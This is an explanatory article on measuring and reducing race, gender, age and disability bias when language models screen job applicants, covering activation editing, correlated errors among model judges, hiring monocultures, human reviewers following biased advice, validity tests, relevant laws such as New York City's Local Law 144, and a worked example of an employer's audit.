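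For a two-dimensional example without the scaling step, suppose the two groups' averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along this direction, so their midpoint *b* is 3.9.

Now suppose a CV with one name produces the activation (6, 3), and the same CV with another name produces (3, −1). Their positions along *u* are 6.0 and 1.0:

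- first name: (6, 3) − 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.74, 1.32)
- second name: (3, −1) + 2.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.74, 1.32)

The two activations are now identical, so the rest of the calculation gives the same result for both names. The edit removes the whole difference here because the original activations differed only along *u*. Any difference in another direction would have remained.

The choice of the midpoint matters because Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the position along the direction to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, the midpoint lies between the two group averages but zero lies outside that range, so setting the position to zero would push activations to positions that may rarely occur in the model.

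### What the edit achieved and what it cost

In the realistic prompts, where instructions had failed, the editing shrank gaps of up to 12 points to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. The directions came from short invented decision scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés and with different employers' details. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work in which a similar method only halved the bias of two small models and transferred poorly between prompts.

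The edit also reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. This is their best evidence that the models were reacting to race, because an edit aimed at race and gender should not have reduced a preference based only on a college's academic strengths.

The table shows how the edit affected each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting.

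| Model | Knowledge test: before → after | Candidates accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. In the simple prompts, where the models had shown little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

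Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. That is plausible for Mistral, which had strongly favoured Black candidates, since removing an advantage lowers the average. It is less convincing for Gemma-3 12B, whose overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If half the candidates are at a 10-point disadvantage, raising them to the level of the others increases the overall rate by only 5 points, so the edit probably also made the model less selective. Running the unedited model on résumés without names would show how far the edited decisions are from the blinded baseline.

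Editing can also leave traces of the attribute, even when it changes the model's output. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests edits that convert Llama-2-7B's activations from one gender to the other. Before any edit, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender 78% of the time. After the simpler edits, this rose to between 89% and 99%, even though the model's next word usually matched the new gender. The paper's own, more complex method reduced the figure to 63%, but it also made a classifier 6.7 percentage points less accurate at recovering the person's profession. Karvonen and Marks' edit instead moves activations to a midpoint, so these figures don't measure what it leaves behind.

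To edit activations, a user needs access to the model's parameters, also called its weights, and must run the model on hardware they control. An employer can therefore edit an openly available model but not a commercial one rented over the internet, though the company that built the commercial model could offer an edited version. The edit also covers only the attributes someone has chosen. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with white candidates and male with female candidates, so their edit does not guarantee equal treatment by age, religion or disability.

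### Associations that don't reach the output

If developers can edit an association inside a model, they might also be able to detect it before it affects anyone. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for associations between demographic groups and expertise in three small open models. They compared the models' activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences a beginner might write. They used the difference as an expertise direction, and scored each user's expertise by where the model's activations fell along it.

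They then attached a description of the user, such as "I'm a woman", to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, and recorded the expertise score and the reading level of the model's answer. The expertise scores varied with race, gender and income, whereas the reading level varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender. Some scores contradicted the familiar stereotype. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. Stating a relevant occupation reduced the differences in two of the models and often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

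When researchers added the direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations, the share of candidates the model would hire rose from 50% to 75%. Subtracting it lowered the share to 25%. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting it lowered the share from 95% to 41%. An association in a model could therefore have little effect in one setting and a large effect in another.

The evidence for hidden race and gender bias is weaker than the summary suggests. The paper's main text reports that race and gender changed the expertise scores, but a figure caption says that the differences were not significant. An appendix also reports no significant differences in the scores when the models screened résumés. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, which makes it doubtful that the direction represented expertise in that task.

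The hiring test also does not establish that the models' behaviour was unbiased. It used 111 résumés, while a yes-or-no audit can need about 870 pairs to detect a gap of 3 points. An association that appeared to have no effect on decisions could have had one too small for the test to detect.

An internal association counts as a bias here only when it changes decisions. Until then, it is a reason to test the model under more varied conditions. Karvonen and Marks explored whether such associations could predict which models would become biased once the prompt named a real employer. In a few models, stronger internal signals related to race and gender seemed to go with larger gaps between groups later. But they had only a few models and many possible ways to analyse them, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

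*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) links internal changes more closely to decisions by comparing models before and after post-training. The study gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations that stated each person's sex, race and disability status. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

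Ten of the finished models had a matching version without post-training. In these pairs, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. Inside Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted the effect of being female or Black towards "yes" by the final layer, and the effect of being disabled slightly towards "no". These results support the suspicion that post-training is a main source of the preference for women and Black candidates in recent audits.

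But post-training also made the models three to four and a half times as responsive to qualifications. Before post-training, they barely reacted to anything in the profile. Much of the growth in demographic effects could come from this general increase in responsiveness, rather than from training that specifically favoured some groups. The general increase doesn't explain which groups the models favoured or penalised. For that, Wang, Shen and Thaler point to Olmo's safety training data, in which examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. They haven't shown that changing the examples would remove the penalty.

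### When a fair decision needs the attribute

Deleting a stated disability would prevent the model from penalising it directly, but could also hide something the employer needs to know. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not merely identical treatment. A deaf applicant may need an interpreter for an interview, and nobody can arrange one without knowing it is needed.

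The attribute can also affect how to interpret a qualification. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, defines fairness as treating people similarly when they are similar with respect to the task. For example, a blind applicant might type 40 words a minute in a test that didn't work with her screen reader, while a sighted applicant types 50. A model given only the scores will rank the sighted applicant higher. A model also told about the screen reader problem has a reason to recommend another test. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, says that trying to achieve fairness by completely ignoring group membership "does not work".

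Career gaps raise a similar problem. A redaction tool might delete "maternity leave" because it reveals the applicant's sex, leaving two years unexplained. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models' answers leaned towards the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, but a model that gives this answer might still mark down a CV with an unexplained gap. Writing "two years of approved leave" would explain the gap without stating the applicant's sex, though a reader might still guess it. Christian and Mazor also think models should learn to give the blinded copy carefully chosen information.

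Models have trouble recognising when a difference between groups matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests counted any difference in how groups were treated as a fault. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. One question is which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid an interviewee to wear. The shop may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice. Telling models to avoid bias could make their answers to such questions worse.

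Some of the questions have answers in law or statistics. Others, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit more Black lecturers, depend on contested values. A low score on the second kind may mean that a model's answers conflict with the test's values, not that the model fails to detect differences.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had the model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, then answer the question based on that decision. Across ten models and four sets of value-based questions, this method gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations, compared with direct answers, self-review, definitions of the two principles, and worked examples.

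That score counts only questions where a difference should matter, so a model that treated every difference as relevant would get a perfect score. Before an employer could rely on the two-step method, it would have to do equally well on questions that call for equal treatment. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting the model's first decision sometimes failed to improve its final answer or made it worse. So a model that is correctly told a disability is relevant may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

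An employer can limit the problem by separating the questions that depend on the hidden attribute from those that don't. A disability seldom affects whether an applicant meets the requirements for a bookkeeping job, so the model can usually judge that from a redacted application. It does affect which adjustments the applicant needs for the interview, and a person can handle that separately. This approach fails when the attribute changes what the evidence means, as with the typing test. In those cases the employer has to give the model the relevant fact, even at the risk of bias.

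## Using models to judge candidates and other people

A fair decision sometimes depends on a fact that could also bias the model, so redaction can't remove every such fact and someone still has to check the model's decisions. This is true for universities ranking students and lenders ranking borrowers as well as for employers. The model's self-reports are a poor guide to its decisions, and telling it to be fair often fails in realistic prompts, so the usual checks are a second model, a human reviewer and a legally required audit.

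### Another model as the auditor

A model can do much of an audit. In the automated search for unverbalized biases, models proposed details to test and wrote the paired inputs, and ordinary software counted how often the verdict flipped. Counting needs no judgement, so an auditing model's own biases can't distort it. Those biases can still affect which details the model proposes, and they matter most if the model has to judge whether a verdict was fair.

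Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

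Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways. This could mean that the models share mistakes, or that the human raters had quirks that no model shared.

A model judges another model too leniently when the two share errors, because it marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In the multiple-choice data, judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge. Similarly, an auditing model that undervalues older applicants may fail to flag another model's biased rejection of one.

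Adding more judges gives diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts *n* judges with correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlate with those of specialised decision models, and that paying for a vendor's higher tier did not remove the correlation.

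Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. For a bias audit, these could be sets of verdicts in which the tester has planted a known bias. An auditing model that misses the planted bias is unlikely to detect real ones reliably.

### When the same person loses everywhere

Correlated errors also affect applicants. Suppose that each of five employers rejects half its applicants. If the decisions are independent, about 3% of people who apply to all five are rejected by all five. If every employer uses the same ranking, the figure is 50%, and a person whom the ranking undervalues cannot get an independent assessment by applying to the others.

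In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether language models could have this effect. They used ten openly available models from different developers, each with and without post-training. For 76 occupations, they generated job advertisements and pairs of applicant profiles based on real labour-market data, and asked the models which applicant to call for an interview. They gave one profile in each pair eight combinations of name and graduation year, signalling a Black or White man or woman who was under 35 or over 45. They ran each version of a pair 20 times, which took 121,600 queries per model.

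An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If the models were independent and equally likely to favour either profile, this would happen about 1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

Most of that increase may not be a fault. Post-training made the models agree much more about which profile was stronger, but only slightly more in their demographic biases. All ten models may be right to reject an applicant in favor of a better-qualified rival. Each test also involved only one rival, so 17.3% is not the share of people who would fail to find a job.

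The differences between groups are harder to defend, because every group had the same profiles. The exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for the older versions of the profiles and 14.5% for the younger ones. Post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger applicants', and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. In Olmo 3, the age bias came from the stage of post-training that also most improved its judgement of qualifications. One alternative explanation is that the models inferred a slow career from the same work history spread over more years.

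### Evidence from tools in use

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real screening decisions by the vendor pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. The vendor's programs, which were not language models, compared their play with that of current employees in the role. Some positions shared a program, even at different companies. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

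Bommasani and colleagues used a rule of thumb from American employment law. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

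Pooling results across jobs hides such gaps when they favor different groups. In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 30 Black and 60 White applicants for one job, and 60 Black and 30 White applicants for the other. The pooled ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio for each job is 0.5.

These unequal outcomes do not by themselves establish bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, says the tools "increase racial bias". The study can't support that claim, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

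The evidence on repeated rejection is stronger. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The average position rejected 41.8% of applicants, so if each position had decided independently, the shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large American employers. There, the number of applicants whom every employer turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce.

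Part of the difference may come from the input. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several companies. The study also did not measure how good the applicants were, and some may have been weak candidates everywhere. Yet when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's programs, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Even the people who got no recommendations for the jobs they sought would have gotten some for other jobs.

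### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that firms sharing one hiring algorithm probably doesn't shut more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms rank them. A firm whose favourite has taken another job moves down its list, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. A single shared algorithm is also easier to inspect for discrimination than 90 different ones.

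The simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides. When 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. But when each firm could hire only one person, using the same model everywhere gave the people hired jobs they liked better, because the top candidates could choose among several offers. It also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applicants to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as applicants to one, compared with seven times as likely under random choices.

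Hedden and Raghavan answer the claim that shared models create unemployment, but an unjustified penalty still does harm because it affects who is left without work. If most models mark down older applicants, older people will be overrepresented among the jobless even if total unemployment stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm is riskier when every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group. The age gaps that Bone and colleagues found are much smaller than that, but they are mostly in the same direction.

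### A person who reviews the verdicts

A common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Because participants had to choose three, anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to favour one racial group.

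Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how real models ranked the résumés, and also tested its reverse. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates, and how often participants did after seeing them.

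| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI → people | Low-status jobs: AI → people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – → 49% | – → 41% |
| Neutral | 50% → 49% | 50% → 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% → 75% | 77% → 70% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26% → 25% | 24% → 23% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% → 90% | 100% → 85% |
| Severely anti-White | 0% → 9% | 0% → 14% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices substantially in some of the severe-bias conditions.

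Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs racial groups with words or pictures suggesting high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking this test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job by up to 13%. The evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was significant, although the order of the tasks had a significant overall interaction with job status. In one comparison, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

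The participants had little reason to reject the advice, since the four main candidates were about equally good. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow a model in choosing a clearly worse candidate. But a small bias changes the most decisions when candidates are close, and in those cases the participants provided almost no protection against it. The time limit probably contributed to this. In 15% of the original trials, participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

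Without AI advice, the participants showed no significant racial preference. Real employers have favoured White names in correspondence experiments, so the online sample may not represent recruiters, and removing the model would not guarantee equal treatment. Bommasani and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how people decide with an algorithm's help. In some studies, following an algorithm led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but in another, people's decisions were more discriminatory when an algorithm guided them.

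A reviewer would be more useful if they judged a random sample of applications, including ones the model had rejected, before seeing its verdicts. Their opinion would then be independent of the model's and could expose bad individual decisions, but a reviewer reading only one version of each application still couldn't detect a gap of three percentage points.

### Looking fair without judging well

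A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass any sufficiently large test for racial bias but would be useless for hiring. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) looked for a less obvious version of this problem in eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. One experiment tested for racial and gender bias using identical résumés, and another tested whether the services could tell qualified applicants from mismatched and unqualified ones.

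Some models that had appeared unbiased could not evaluate the applicants properly and relied on matching keywords. A keyword matcher might give credit for "payroll software" to someone who wrote that they had never used it. It would make the same mistake whatever the applicant's name, so a test that only changes names would not reveal it. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". Webster used ChatGPT-4o, one of the models under test, to confirm how well qualified the invented applicants were, which is one weakness of the study.

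In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they had models write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made a better version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, or a worse one by removing required ones. A valid screener should choose the better résumé in each of these pairs. They also made equally qualified pairs that differed in wording and in signals of race and gender, for which the right answer was to decline to choose.

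The table gives results for five of the nine models. The first two columns average the results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini, and the last covers software engineering jobs.

| Model | Found the better résumé, one qualification apart | Found it, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
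| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |

Employers need to test a model on both equal and unequal pairs of candidates to tell whether it is fair or just indecisive. On pairs based on real résumés, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equal candidates 98% of the time, but it found the better candidate only 43% of the time when the candidates were unequal. A test that used only equal candidates would make it look excellent, largely because it often declined to choose whether or not one candidate was better.

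A model that is good at identifying stronger candidates is not necessarily fair either. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, White men generally had the lowest selection rates. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at identifying stronger candidates but still showed clear gaps in selection rates, while the gaps for GPT-5 were negligible.

In this study, the "better" candidate is the one with an extra listed qualification, which doesn't show who would do the job well. Castleman and colleagues chose not to use human ratings as the standard because recruiters make mistakes and have biases too. Their results therefore can't show whether a recruiter would do better than these models on the same pairs.

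Lenders can eventually compare a model's forecasts with repayments, but only for people who received loans, so the comparison misses applicants whom the model wrongly refused. Schools can have several teachers mark the same anonymous essays and check whether the model's marks differ from theirs more than the teachers' marks differ from one another. But close agreement could mean that the model and the teachers share a bias, such as one against a dialect.

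### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the kind of bias audit discussed here. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates in the city unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) defines the auditor as an impartial "person or group". It excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. So neither a model's statement about itself nor a vendor's audit of its own product can satisfy the law.

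The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The rule sets no minimum ratio, and one of its examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

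The law leaves several gaps:

- It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters merely consider the score may fall outside the law, even though Wilson and colleagues' participants followed such advice closely.
- The law requires comparisons of outcomes but not paired inputs, so the ratios can't isolate bias.
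- The auditor may use data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's sample calculation appears to merge them, which can hide gaps in individual jobs.
- As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, the audits cover only race and gender. They would miss the age bias that Bone and colleagues found in most of their models.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and they may not use it in a discriminatory way,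 according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, assess borrowers' creditworthiness or decide university admissions. Developers must examine their data for possible biases and design the system so that people can oversee it. Developers of hiring systems carry out the required conformity assessment themselves, without an outside auditor. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

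The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is about who is responsible when a vendor's software screens people out. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. In July 2024 the court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated or created a duty to audit it, but the first means that vendors,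 as well as their customers, may have to defend their tools in court.

### An employer tests a denial

Suppose a New York company wants to use a model to screen applicants for a delivery scheduler job. A manager asks the model whether it is biased against any group, and it answers no. That answer is almost no evidence that the model is unbiased, because a biased model would probably give the same one. The manager then asks which details might affect its verdicts, and the answer includes gaps in employment. The company plans to test those, along with names, graduation years, dialect and AI-written cover letters.

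It first tests the model's competence, using its own prompt and job description. It makes 200 pairs of applications in which one applicant lacks a required skill, and the model prefers the better applicant in 188. Two recruiters judge the same pairs without seeing the model's answers, and choose the better applicant in 183 and 179. The model can evidently read these applications about as well as the recruiters. The result doesn't show that the applicants it chooses will be good at the job, or that it treats groups alike.

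The company then makes 900 pairs for each detail on the list. For graduation year, the model invites 360 of the younger versions and 327 of the older ones. The verdict differs in 99 pairs, favouring the younger version in 66 and the older in 33. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in a thousand tries, which is strong enough evidence of a bias even after allowing for five tests. The model's denial was wrong about age, at least for this job and this prompt.

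For names, 48 pairs flip in favour of White applicants and 42 in favour of Black ones. The gap is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to +2.7. The company has not found a racial bias, but it hasn't ruled out a bias of two percentage points. It also can't tell from these counts whether the 90 flips are random or come from opposite biases that cancel out. To find out, it would need to run the same applications repeatedly.

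Next, the company deletes the graduation year and runs the 900 applications again. The model invites 330 applicants, close to the number it invited from the older versions, so the year had mainly been helping younger applicants. Software can delete the year from every application before the model reads it. The dates of early jobs may still reveal a person's age, so the company removes those too and tests new pairs that differ only in the remaining clues, such as old-fashioned job titles.

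Recruiters review a random sample of applications each month, including rejected ones, and record their decisions before seeing the model's. This can catch errors that no one thought to test for, such as a misread qualification. The sample is too small to detect a bias of a few points.

The company must also hire an independent auditor. Because the company has never used the tool, the auditor can use test data or other employers' records. If the impact ratios are 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.98 for women, the company can publish those figures and meet its duty under the city's law, although they do not measure differences by age or explain the remaining differences.

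Six months later, the vendor replaces the model. The old results no longer apply, but the company has kept its pairs and can run them on the new model the same day.
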